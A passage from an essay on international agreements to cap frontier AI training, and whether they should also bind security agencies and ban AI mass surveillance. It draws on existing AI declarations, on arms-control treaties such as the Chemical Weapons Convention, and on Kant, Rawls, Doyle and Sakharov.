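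Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let development above a threshold continue under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's information security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is meant to address malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and malfunction, from biased output to loss of control. Scholefield and colleagues exclude risks to jobs, the environment and global equality because, they say, the proposals they review do not directly apply to them. They do not list government surveillance among either the risks the treaty addresses or those they exclude.

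Their case for an international agreement may explain the omission. They argue that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, that harm from AI crosses borders, and that competition leads states to neglect safety. Only the first clearly applies to domestic surveillance, which runs on chips from the same supply chain. Finke lists risks that the parties to a training limit might have in mind, including rogue AI, failures of military deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment. The list also omits surveillance, though Finke does not claim it is complete.

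### Two proposals that could include domestic use

Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid framework convention with general commitments and few strict ones, and it has no such limit. They chose a wide scope because they think separate agreements on separate problems would leave gaps. States do not yet agree on domestic use, so it would probably start among the general commitments and might later get its own protocol.

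The Vienna Convention of 1985 on protecting the ozone layer contained mostly general duties, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals two years later. An AI treaty could add a protocol on surveillance in the same way. But states usually choose whether to join a protocol, and the governments that rely most on surveillance would have the least reason to join this one.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent figures signed in September 2025, is the only one of these proposals that puts mass surveillance alongside the dangers of frontier AI. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. The call does not specify these red lines, but its organisers suggest examples, including control of nuclear weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, social scoring and mass surveillance.

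Proponents of the red lines want them to build on what governments have already accepted, and for surveillance they cite UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. That is a fair argument to make to any government that adopted the Recommendation. But it is a much less convincing guide to what those governments would sign, because they accepted the sentence on surveillance on the understanding that nobody would enforce it.

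### What both powers have accepted

The table compares the instruments and the main drafts. "In" means that a government has signed, endorsed or helped to adopt a text, whether or not the text is binding.

| Instrument | Binding? | Development or use | Civil or military | Domestic use | China and the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, once in force | Mainly use | Civil | Covered, with a security exemption | China out; US signed, not ratified |
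| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | No | Both | Within UNESCO's mandate | Covered; opposes mass surveillance | China in; US not a member at adoption |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | No | Both | Civil | General human rights terms | Both in |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | No | Both | Civil | Open to discussion | Both in at first; US later opposed the panel's members |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Mainly development | Not specified | General human rights terms | Both in |
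| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | No | Both | Not specified | No specific rule | US in; China out |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Both | Mainly civil | No specific rule | China in; US out |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | Both | Mainly civil | No specific rule | Both in |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | Both | Military | Not covered | US in; China out |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Both | Civil | Covered, with a security exemption | Neither, though their companies must comply in the EU |
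| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | No | Use | Military | Not covered | Both in |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | Not specified | Not specified | No rule | Both in |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | No, and unwritten | Use | Military | Not covered | Both in |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Would be | Development | Both | Not covered, except for whistleblowers | Written for both to lead |
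| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Would be | Development | General-purpose models | Not among the risks addressed | Proposal only |
| Framework convention of Villalobos and Maas | Would be | Both | Open | Could be covered by protocol | Proposal only |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Seeks an enforceable agreement | Both | Both | Mass surveillance a suggested red line | Proposal only |

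The seven existing AI texts that both China and the United States have accepted are all non-binding. Several are broad, such as the UN resolutions of 2024, which cover nearly every civil use of AI. Scher and colleagues are counting on the two powers to accept a binding agreement if its scope is narrow enough, but the record contains no test of this.

Weak terms have not been enough to bring in both China and the United States. China did not join the political declaration on military AI, which is non-binding and covers only that field, and the United States did not sign the Paris statement, which imposed no obligations. Whether a country joins seems to depend on who drafted the text and who was in office at the time, as well as on what the text covers.

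The record also does not show that rules on domestic use keep the United States and China out of binding agreements. The only two binding instruments in the table are European. China took no part in negotiating either and could not simply have joined. The United States signed one of them, the Council of Europe convention, and its officials had asked for wider coverage of security agencies than the Europeans would accept.

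Both governments have endorsed general language that covers domestic use, and China has accepted the term "mass surveillance". Neither has accepted an international definition of that term for AI, or any outside check on whether it complies. The EU AI Act has the most detailed definitions for a negotiator who wants to add a ban on certain domestic uses to an agreement limiting AI training, but the Act does not apply them to member states' security services.

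## How weapons treaties treat a state's conduct at home

Weapons treaties are better evidence than AI declarations of what the United States and China will accept, because the treaties are binding and several include both countries. Both are parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Only China has joined the Arms Trade Treaty, and neither has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a broad AI agreement, since it forbids governments to poison their own people but makes an exception for law enforcement.

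### Nuclear inspectors and apartheid

Article III of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons, which are most of its parties, to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere on their territory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts this material to weapons. The treaty has no clause on how a state treats its people, so apartheid in South Africa could not violate it. South Africa joined in July 1991, and inspectors began accounting for its enriched uranium later that year, more than two years before the black majority could vote.

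Version 2 of the hypothetical AI agreement, which binds security agencies but has no rules on surveillance, follows the same design as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from compulsory safeguards, though they have opened some civilian sites voluntarily. A limit on AI training would have to subject the United States and China to the kind of inspection that the nuclear treaty does not require of them.

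### Bans that apply inside a country

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The treaty defines these as mines designed to explode when a person touches or comes near them. The ban therefore applies whether a government lays them against an invading army, a rebel group or smugglers. Parties must also clear the mines already in their own soil, and may keep only a few to train people in clearing them.

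Simple bans of this kind have a good record. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that states at war have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. But five European Union members that border Russia have since left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the military threat from Russia, not any need for mines in domestic policing.

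The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, originally applied mainly to wars between states. In 2001 its parties extended it to armed conflicts within a state, for governments that accept the amendment, as the United States and China have. The amendment excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence", and preserves a government's right to maintain law and order by all legitimate means. The convention therefore restricts an army fighting rebels in its own country, but not police facing a crowd. This gives a government a reason to classify a rebellion as a riot if it wants to use the restricted weapons.

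Looser rules for the police sometimes have a legitimate purpose. In an 1899 declaration, states agreed not to use expanding bullets in war, but many police forces use them because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

### The policing exception in the chemical convention

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, promise "never under any circumstances" to make, keep or use the weapons it bans. The ban applies in peace as well as war, so it covers a government's attack on its own population.

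The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an exception for law enforcement in its definition of a chemical weapon. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine and "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Jean-Pascal Zanders, an analyst whom the Acronym Institute quoted in 2002, said that the convention bans purposes rather than chemicals. For example, a city may disinfect its water with chlorine, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

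The convention defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure. Parties must declare which ones they hold, and soldiers may not use them as a method of warfare. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the American think tank CNAS, calls it perverse that a state may gas rioting civilians but not enemy troops. A practical reason for the difference is that troops exposed to tear gas may mistake it for a deadlier chemical and retaliate with one.

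But the convention does not define law enforcement, and the word "including" suggests that the term covers more than riot control. The text therefore left unclear whether police could use chemicals stronger than tear gas.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian special forces filled the building with a knockout gas and stormed it. They freed most of the hostages, but 130 died, including ten children, according to The Moscow Times (2011). The health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. He also denied that the operation had used any substance covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Uses Opiate-Based Gas on Militants* (2002).

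Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the government could have foreseen the danger. The court's judgment, *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, records their claim that Peru had asked American officials in 1997 about using a similar gas to end a hostage crisis, and that the Americans advised against it because 400 hostages would have needed a thousand doctors at once. The court found no violation in the decision to use the gas, but found violations in the planning of the rescue and in the later investigation. It was applying human rights law and had no power to enforce the chemical convention. No party to the convention used its procedures to challenge Russia.

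The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2002) asked whether Russia's possession of the gas suggested a covert weapons programme. The exception makes this hard to answer, because a government can say that its chemicals are for the police. The Acronym Institute also reported that the Pentagon had sought bids for research on "non-lethal" chemicals for military or police use.

Before the siege, the debate over such weapons was largely speculative. Sceptics feared that the label "non-lethal" would help governments weaken the chemical and biological treaties. *The meaning of Moscow* (Fidler, 2005) describes the siege as the event that made the debate about actual deaths.

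### Syria and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. It surrendered the stockpile it declared, but the attacks continued. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, blamed the Syrian military for attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017, according to *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021), from the Chinese state media outlet CCTV+.

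These attacks broke a clear rule on domestic use. The Syrian government denied them and did not claim they were policing, a defence that would have failed anyway. The convention bars police from holding sarin, which is on its strictest list, and no one could plausibly describe dropping a chlorine bomb on a town as law enforcement.

The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. China objected that some countries had pushed for the vote for geopolitical reasons and had damaged the OPCW's reputation. The penalty was mild. Lamberth and Scharre regard fear of retaliation in kind as the main reason states obey arms-control rules, but other governments cannot retaliate against Syria by gassing their own citizens. This is part of why such a breach is hard to punish.

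The convention also protects individuals. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in Russia with novichok, a nerve agent. Jakob writes in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that many governments declared that even an attack on one person counts as use of a chemical weapon. In October 2021 Britain, on behalf of 45 parties, formally asked Russia to explain the case, which Russia had ten days to do under the convention. Russia denied responsibility and sent its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden, Britain and the OPCW. Neither side accepted the other's answers.

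The accusers could have gone further by requesting a challenge inspection. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that any party may request one anywhere on another party's territory. No party did so in the convention's first 25 years.

### How the parties narrowed the exception

In 2008, Switzerland formally raised the issue of police using chemicals such as fentanyl, and Australia and the United States later supported Switzerland. These chemicals act on the central nervous system, whereas tear gas mainly irritates the eyes, nose and throat. Doctors can use them safely by adjusting the dose for each patient, but police cannot do this when they release them as an aerosol, a cloud of fine particles or droplets, because the cloud spreads unevenly and people react differently. The dose must also be high enough to work quickly. The OPCW's scientific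 advisers therefore concluded in 2018 that the margin between knocking people out and killing them could be very small.

In December 2021 the parties adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which states that such use is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision does not affect tear gas, and it does not settle whether police may use other chemicals or other means of delivery, such as injection. The US State Department's claim that the vote effectively ended the exemption (LatestLY, 2021) is therefore too broad. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that any toxic chemical the decision does not mention is acceptable as a police weapon.

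States could not reach consensus, so Switzerland requested a vote. Jakob reports that 85 states voted in favour and 10 against, while 33 abstained. Some abstainers, including the State of Palestine, objected to the procedure rather than the substance. Opponents said the decision effectively amended the convention without a formal amendment, which a single negative vote can block. Russia's envoy told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision did not specify which of about 10,000 substances it covered and would have no practical consequences.

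### Did the exception weaken the convention or make it possible?

The exception did some harm. It gave Russia an argument for using a gas that killed over a hundred hostages, and the parties took 19 years to reject that argument, over Russia's objection. The State Department has also long worried that some countries disguise work on offensive weapons as work for the police. The department did not name those countries in the statement that LatestLY reported, so the statement is weak evidence of how often this happens.

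The convention probably could not have attracted its 193 parties without the exception. Its definition of a toxic chemical covers anything that temporarily incapacitates people through its effect on the body. Without the exception, tear gas in a police station would be a chemical weapon, and so would the drugs that American states use for lethal injections. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, an earlier ban on gas warfare, until 1975, partly because it did not accept that the protocol covered tear gas. It would probably have refused a treaty that also took tear gas away from its police. But no one offered governments a version without the exception, so this cannot be certain.

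The exception did not prevent the convention's main achievements. The OPCW (2021) reported that the convention's parties had destroyed over 98 per cent of declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban on chemical weapons among the absolute bans that have succeeded. Their assessment is fair for war, because the exception does not let soldiers use gas in battle.

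The damage seems to have come mostly from leaving "law enforcement" undefined. The rules for tear gas, which define it and require states to declare it, have caused less trouble. An AI agreement with a policing exception would work better if it listed the permitted uses and required parties to declare them.

### Arms exports and the buyer's own people

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates a state's arms sales but not its use of weapons at home. Its preamble reaffirms every state's right to regulate conventional arms "exclusively within its territory". However, Article 6 requires an exporter to refuse a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If the exporter lacks that knowledge, Article 7 requires it to assess whether the buyer could use the arms for serious violations of human rights, consider ways to reduce the risk,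 and refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains.

These articles make a foreign government's treatment of its own people a legal reason to refuse it weapons. But each exporting state does its own assessment, and a government that makes its own rifles can use them on protesters without an exporter's approval.

### Applying these techniques to AI

Negotiators could take three techniques from these treaties: they could ban an object, ban certain uses with an exception for policing, or control exports.

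Banning surveillance systems as objects works only if they have a recognisable design. Governments could prohibit equipment built to match every passing face against a database. But cameras, chips and matching software each have lawful uses, and a ministry could combine them after inspectors left.

The same technique suits frontier models better, because training them takes many specialised chips. The ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues would work like the mine ban. It would deny future models above the ceiling to the police as well as the army, though both would keep the models they already have.

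Negotiators would also have to lower the ceiling as training methods improved. Lamberth and Scharre cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10²² in three years. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow such progress.

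A policing exception would work badly in a ban on surveillance. The chemical convention mainly forbids acts of war, so its exception for some policing leaves most of the ban intact. But most domestic surveillance is policing or something a government can call policing, so a general exception would permit much of what a surveillance ban was meant to stop. The convention's test of types and quantities would not help much either. A police force has no use for artillery shells full of tear gas, so finding them would suggest a purpose other than policing. A face-recognition system must scan everyone on a street to find one robber, and its size does not show whether the police are also following everyone else. The EU AI Act's short list of permitted searches, most of which need approval in advance, is a better model than the convention's undefined term "law enforcement".

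A policing exception would defeat a limit on frontier models. A model trained to help detectives might also be able to write malware, so an interior ministry could build what the agreement was meant to prevent. The chemical convention avoids this problem by allowing no policing exception for its most dangerous substances. A training ceiling that binds security agencies, as in version 2, would avoid it in the same way.

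Export controls could restrain the trade in surveillance systems. An exporter could apply the tests in Articles 6 and 7 when a foreign police force wants to buy face-recognition software. This would put some pressure on governments that depend on imports, but almost none on the United States or China, which can build their own systems.

For frontier models, chips are the easiest export to control. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Lamberth and Scharre think such controls can work even if some chips get through, because a developer needs so many of them. The controls are much less effective once someone has trained a model, because running it takes far less computing power and anyone can copy it. Export licences can't control a model that a foreign police force can download. Developers released open equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E, two early OpenAI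 systems, 14 and 15 months after the originals.

### Where the analogy with weapons fails

A landmine is a separate object with one main use, but the same general-purpose AI model might both summarise court files and sort intercepted messages. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and liken a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing not to industrialise. A ban on "surveillance models" would have a similar problem, because offices and hospitals would also use many of the models it needed to cover.

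A technology can have many uses and still be regulated. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chlorine and fentanyl, which both have many uses, by banning certain purposes. But chemical attacks leave evidence that the government responsible may not control. Survivors can describe their symptoms, and investigators can test soil and blood. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden identified the nerve agent in samples from Navalny after he had left Russia. By contrast, people whose messages a government has analysed with AI have no symptoms to report and may never find out.

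Cold War negotiators could not easily tell which missiles carried nuclear warheads, so several treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever they carried. Limits on chips and data centres do something similar for AI training. Surveillance has fewer visible parts that a treaty could limit instead. A visitor who counts the cameras in a city still cannot tell whether software is matching the faces they record, and a system that filters messages needs no cameras.

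Inspectors could examine a state's surveillance software, but the state could change it as soon as they left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that monitoring devices might one day report every change. States already hesitate to let rivals inspect their weapons, because inspections can expose weaknesses. A device that monitored a security service's surveillance software would raise the same fear.

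## Whether lasting agreement requires just states: Kant, Rawls and their critics

Even a well-drafted treaty fails if a party abandons it once it is strong enough to do without it. The argument from justice is that unjust governments do this. It comes mainly from two philosophers, Immanuel Kant in eighteenth-century Prussia and the American John Rawls two centuries later. Both thought that justice within states helps peace between them last, but both also limited what states may do about injustice in other states.

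### Kant's peace among republics

Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795; modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2010) is written as a draft treaty and opens by distinguishing a truce from a peace. A government that signs only because it is too exhausted to fight on, and secretly plans to revive its claims later, has only suspended hostilities.

Kant wanted every state to have a republican constitution so that peace would last. He meant representative government under law, with an executive that does not also make the laws, so a constitutional monarchy could qualify. He argued that the citizens of a republic, who have to consent to a war, will usually refuse because they know that they would do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and inherit the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property bears few of these burdens and may go to war for trivial reasons.

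This explanation depends on who suffers from a decision, not on the citizens of republics being kinder than other people. It therefore gives less reason to expect republics to keep to a limit on AI training, because breaking the limit need not start a war. The citizens whose consent the government needs might well support a breach, even if they would never support an invasion, because they could receive the gains, such as new medicines or a military lead, while foreigners would bear much of the risk.

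Kant's fifth preliminary article forbids any state to interfere by force with the constitution or government of another. He argues that a country whose laws shock its neighbours does them no harm by its bad example, which may serve as a warning. He allows outsiders to take sides only when a state has already split in two and each part claims the whole. The article binds states at once and in all circumstances, because interference would make the independence of every state insecure.

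The fifth article rules out forcing a government to stop spying on its people, but not a treaty clause that the government freely accepts. Kant's own plan contains such a clause, which requires republican constitutions. But that clause concerns who holds power, whereas a ban on AI surveillance concerns one way of using it. A government could obey the ban and still let one man decide on war, which by Kant's reasoning is the main cause of instability.

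### Rawls on liberal and decent peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) asks what rules just societies would accept for dealing with one another. He distinguishes "peoples", which limit their aims to what others could reasonably accept, from "states" in the traditional sense, which pursue power and wealth without that limit. His eight principles for peoples include keeping treaties, honouring human rights and not intervening in one another's affairs.

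Liberal peoples are reasonably just constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not democratic in this sense, but they are peaceful, respect human rights and consult every group in society before making decisions. Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but other religions flourish, and non-Muslims serve as senior army officers. Representatives of each group can object to a policy, and the government must reply. Such dissent has led to reforms in women's rights there.

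Rawls thinks liberal peoples should accept Kazanistan as an equal, and should not impose sanctions on it or even offer it subsidies to become more liberal. He says that how peoples treat each other and how they treat their own members are "two different things".

Three other types of society fall outside this group. Benevolent absolutisms respect human rights but give their members no meaningful say in politics. Burdened societies face historical or economic conditions that make good government very difficult. Outlaw states refuse to comply with the law of peoples, by waging war for their own advantage or violating human rights at home. Liberal and decent peoples need not tolerate outlaw states, and in grave cases may use sanctions or force against them.

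Much therefore depends on which human rights count. Rawls's short list includes:

- life, with the means of subsistence and security;
- freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation;
- enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
- personal property;
- formal equality, which means treating similar cases alike.

Rawls's list of human rights mentions neither privacy nor free speech, but he adds in a footnote that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could all count as human rights proper, pending questions of interpretation. That range includes Article 12, which protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy, but not Article 19, which protects freedom of expression. On this reading, a government that used AI to read everyone's messages without cause might violate rights that bind every state. Using AI to censor the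 news would not by itself violate those rights, but a government that did so could hardly count as decent in Rawls's sense if it silenced dissent it was supposed to answer.

### Why shared principles might outlast a truce

Rawls contrasts two ways peace can be stable. One is a modus vivendi, which rests on a balance of forces, so a side that becomes strong enough loses its reason to comply.

Stability "for the right reasons" rests on what Rawls calls moral learning. When peoples keep certain rules for some time, and each can see that the others intend to keep them, they come to trust one another and find that the rules serve them well. Eventually they accept the rules as an ideal of conduct, which gives each a reason to comply that does not depend on its relative strength.

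Even then, a people honours fair terms only "when assured that other peoples will do so as well", so an AI agreement among just states would still need inspectors or some other source of assurance. Rawls also says that a society of liberal peoples must remain stable as their relative success changes. By success he means such things as social justice, culture and economic well-being. He expressly leaves out military prowess, the kind of success that advances in AI seem most likely to redistribute.

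A truce can also grow into a principled agreement, because moral learning can begin with self-interest. Rawls compares this process to religious toleration, which people accepted gradually and at first reluctantly. A limit on AI that two rivals adopt out of fear might likewise become a settled principle if it lasts long enough.

### The argument from justice in four premises

Applied to frontier AI, the argument runs as follows:

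1. An unjust government acts only on its rulers' interests.
2. A government that acts only on interests keeps an agreement only while doing so pays.
3. Advances in AI will sooner or later make it pay to break a limit on frontier AI.
4. A just people would keep the limit even then.

If all four premises are true, only just parties can keep a lasting limit on frontier AI. The second premise is nearly true by definition if "interests" include reputation and the value of future agreements, but the other three are open to serious doubt.

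### Do unjust governments act only on interests?

Rawls would reject this as a general claim. Kazanistan is unjust by liberal standards, yet it keeps its word to other peoples for the same kind of reason as liberal peoples. The premise is more plausible for outlaw states, which Rawls calls "aggressive and dangerous". But he concedes in another footnote that some governments violate the rights of minorities without planning to attack their neighbours. He classes them as outlaws because of their conduct at home, which leaves open whether they would comply with a limit on AI training.

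Real democracies also fall short of Rawls's ideal. He says the United States overturned democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, prompted by "monopolistic and oligarchic interests" and without the public's knowledge. In his account, a liberal people needs fair opportunities, a decent distribution of income, work for those who want it, basic health care and public funding of elections. Where politicians depend on wealthy donors instead, he expects lobbyists to write the laws. If injustice makes a government follow narrow interests, the premise applies, to some degree, to the United States as well as China.

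Many of Rawls's critics think he asks too little of governments. Tasioulas (2002), in *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, objects to Rawls's minimal list of human rights and sees no need to settle for Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined nonliberal state, as the best we can realistically hope for. Audard also finds his criteria for tolerating nonliberal societies too relaxed, though she notes that cultural relativists such as John Gray find his theory too universal. Foerster's London School of Economics thesis defends Rawls by arguing that he wanted to guide liberal societies towards a stable peace, not to describe a fully just world.

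With a longer list of rights, more governments would fail to meet the standard. That would not show that these governments break treaties, because the critics' complaint is about what governments owe their people.

The philosophers Charles Beitz and Allen Buchanan share the complaint about rights, but they also doubt Rawls's picture of the world as a set of separate, united peoples. States' economies depend on one another, and states contain groups that disagree about justice. This disagreement creates a difficulty for moral learning, because a country may have no view that survives a change of government. The United States, for example, has left and rejoined UNESCO under different administrations.

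### Does a truce end when power shifts?

Defenders of modus vivendi think Rawls sets the standard too high. In *Motives and Modus Vivendi*, Schweitzer (2018) reports that they think it matters little whether people coexist peacefully for moral or nonmoral reasons, because peace and security are valuable either way. Schweitzer herself wants the parties to show some mutuality in reaching their terms. Gray, quoted by Ferrara, judges a regime's legitimacy by how well it mediates between rival values, including rival ideals of justice.

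Whether interests can hold an agreement together depends partly on how the gain from a breach compares with the value of continued restraint. Suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth 3 units to a government, and a breach would bring a one-time gain, g, but end the agreement and leave it worth nothing. If the government values each year at 90 per cent of the one before, continued restraint is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. The government complies as long as g is below 30.

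A shift in power that raises g from 10 to 25 therefore leaves the agreement intact, but one that raises it to 35 ends it. If the government values each year at only half the one before, restraint is worth 6, and a gain of 10 is enough to make a breach worthwhile. A dictator who fears a coup or a president who faces an election may think this way. The calculation also assumes that the other side discovers a breach at once. A government that expects to hide a breach can expect to get the gain and keep the agreement.

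A state that breached a limit on frontier AI might gain a lasting military lead, which could be worth more to it than any amount of restraint. This is the best reason to doubt that self-interest would keep states to an agreement. But a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence would also expect its own breach to harm it, so it could lose by defecting however far ahead it was. The worry then is that its beliefs will change, because it might defect if its scientists told it, rightly or wrongly, that they had learned to control such a system.

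Hedley Bull and Terry Nardin, two theorists of international order, offer a different reply to Rawls. Bull argued that states with little else in common share an interest in limiting violence and in having promises kept. Nardin argued that states can live under common rules without agreeing on a common purpose, as drivers going to different places obey the same traffic laws. Rawls took his eight principles largely from traditional international law, and he notes that Nardin gives a similar list. Governments accepted many of these rules when few states were democracies.

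History thus supports Bull and Nardin's view that unjust states can share rules. It is less clear what keeps a rule in force once one state can safely ignore it. Bull thought this depended partly on the balance of power, which a breakthrough in AI could upset.

### Do just peoples keep agreements when a breach pays?

The best-known evidence that justice at home affects conduct abroad comes from the political scientist Michael Doyle. In *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (1983), he compared a list of the world's liberal regimes since the eighteenth century, whose number grew from three to 49, with a list of wars. He counted a country as liberal only if it had a market economy with private property, legal rights for its citizens, representative government and independence from outside control. He found that no two constitutionally secure liberal states had fought a war with each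 other.

A few exceptions barely weaken the pattern. Peru and Ecuador fought, but within one to three years of a liberal regime taking office. Doyle considers this too soon for the regime's pacifying effects to take hold. Lebanon seems to have sent a few jets into Israel at the start of the 1967 war, then took no further part.

The pattern concerns pairs of liberal states, however, and an agreement between the United States and China would be between a liberal state and a nonliberal one. Liberal states have fought many wars with nonliberal ones, and Doyle's later essay *Liberal internationalism* describes them as prone to make war despite having created a "separate peace" among themselves. Avoiding war is also different from keeping an arms agreement, which statistical studies of treaty compliance test more directly.

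In *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2* (1983), Doyle finds that liberal states cause some of the trouble in their relations with nonliberal states. Liberals who see a government coercing its own people tend to conclude that it must also be aggressive abroad. They suspected a plot to take over the world when the Soviet Union refused to negotiate, and a subtler plot when it offered to. Doyle blames this distrust, together with limited trade and the influence of special interests on elected governments, for missed chances to control arms. He also thinks the distrust helps explain why the United States took ten years to exploit the split between China and the Soviet Union.

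Doyle accepts that such suspicions were sometimes right, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did sometimes wage campaigns of aggression. But on his account, an agreement between liberal and repressive states can fail not only because the repressive state defects when it would gain by doing so, but also because the liberal state refuses to believe that the repressive one is complying. The test-ban treaty of 1963 shows that such an agreement can survive both dangers.

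Just states also sometimes leave agreements that have become burdensome. The five European Union members that left the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia are all democracies. Rawls could defend their withdrawal, because he counts protecting territory and citizens among a liberal people's legitimate interests. A democracy that abandoned a limit on AI because it feared falling behind could use the same defence. A people that cares about justice may refuse to break a promise for profit, but when it is tempted to break a limit on frontier AI, the reason will usually seem to be security.

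### Poor partners and the content of a treaty

Even if unjust states do make poor partners, it doesn't follow that a treaty must regulate their injustice. A lender who distrusts a borrower can ask for collateral or refuse the loan. If he distrusts the borrower for being cruel to his family, he still gains little by requiring kindness in the contract, because the borrower could break that promise too.

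A ban on AI surveillance has the same weakness. The argument from justice assumes that an unjust government keeps only the promises that serve its interests. Such a government will obey the ban only if other parties can punish violations severely enough to deter it. But then they could use the same pressure to enforce the limit on training, which was their original aim.

One reply is that the ban might slowly change the government. At first the government complies because the other side offers something in return. After some years without mass surveillance, critics can organise, and the next generation of leaders has to answer to them. This is possible, and it resembles Rawls's account of moral learning. But the government would have to obey a rule that threatens its survival for long enough to start obeying such rules willingly. A ruler who foresees that threat has good reason to cheat early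 or not to sign.

Rawls himself does not treat an arms agreement as a means of reform. He wants promoting human rights to be a fixed concern of foreign policy, and he allows pressure on outlaw states. But he also expects liberal and decent peoples to keep some nuclear weapons to deter outlaw states for as long as such states exist. The AI equivalent would let just states keep models that they deny to others, which would conflict with a ceiling that binds everyone equally, whether or not the agreement mentions surveillance.

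Whether it is right to sign an agreement with a cruel government is a separate moral question. There may also be other reasons to regulate domestic use. For example, if free speech helps outsiders detect a hidden training run, negotiators could want to protect it for that reason, even if doing so made the government no more just.

### When one side pulls ahead

Ten years after the United States and China sign the hypothetical agreement to cap AI training, one of them could discover a training method that would let it build a model far more capable than any the other could build for two years.

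Under version 1, which exempts both states' security agencies, the leading government can hand the project to its intelligence service without breaking the agreement. A democratic government could do this as easily as a repressive one, and its officials could truthfully tell the legislature that they were honouring the treaty. A people that had come to believe in the limit might hold back, but its rival couldn't know that, because nobody inspects the exempt agencies.

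Version 3 binds the security agencies and bans AI mass surveillance. A government that wants to use its lead must now cheat or withdraw, and inspectors might catch it if it cheats. The surveillance ban adds little to this restraint. If the leading government depends on watching its people, the ban gives it another reason to withdraw, since withdrawal would free it from both rules.

If the less repressive side has the lead, its leaders may also want to withdraw. Under version 3 they can cite any sign of surveillance in the other country as a breach, and Doyle's history suggests they would assume the worst about such signs. A repressive government with the lead could do the same if a democracy's agencies were found spying on their own citizens.

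In both cases, version 3 is more stable than version 1 mainly because it binds the security agencies. Version 2 also binds them, without any rule on surveillance.

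## Whether a closed state can be trusted to keep an agreement

An agreement restrains security agencies only if outsiders can find out what the agencies do. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, thought this was difficult in a closed state, where people cannot freely publish, travel or criticise their rulers. He believed other countries had little reason to trust such a state to keep an agreement, and concluded that lasting disarmament depended on civil rights.

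### From disarmament to civil rights

In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* (1975), Sakharov called disarmament and international security "inconceivable without an open society". By an open society he meant one with freedom of information and conscience, and the right to publish, to travel and to choose where to live. The Soviet government would not let him collect the prize in Oslo, so his wife, Elena Bonner, read the lecture for him. He returned to the argument in *The Danger of Thermonuclear War* (1983), an open letter to the American physicist Sidney Drell, written in internal exile in Gorky.

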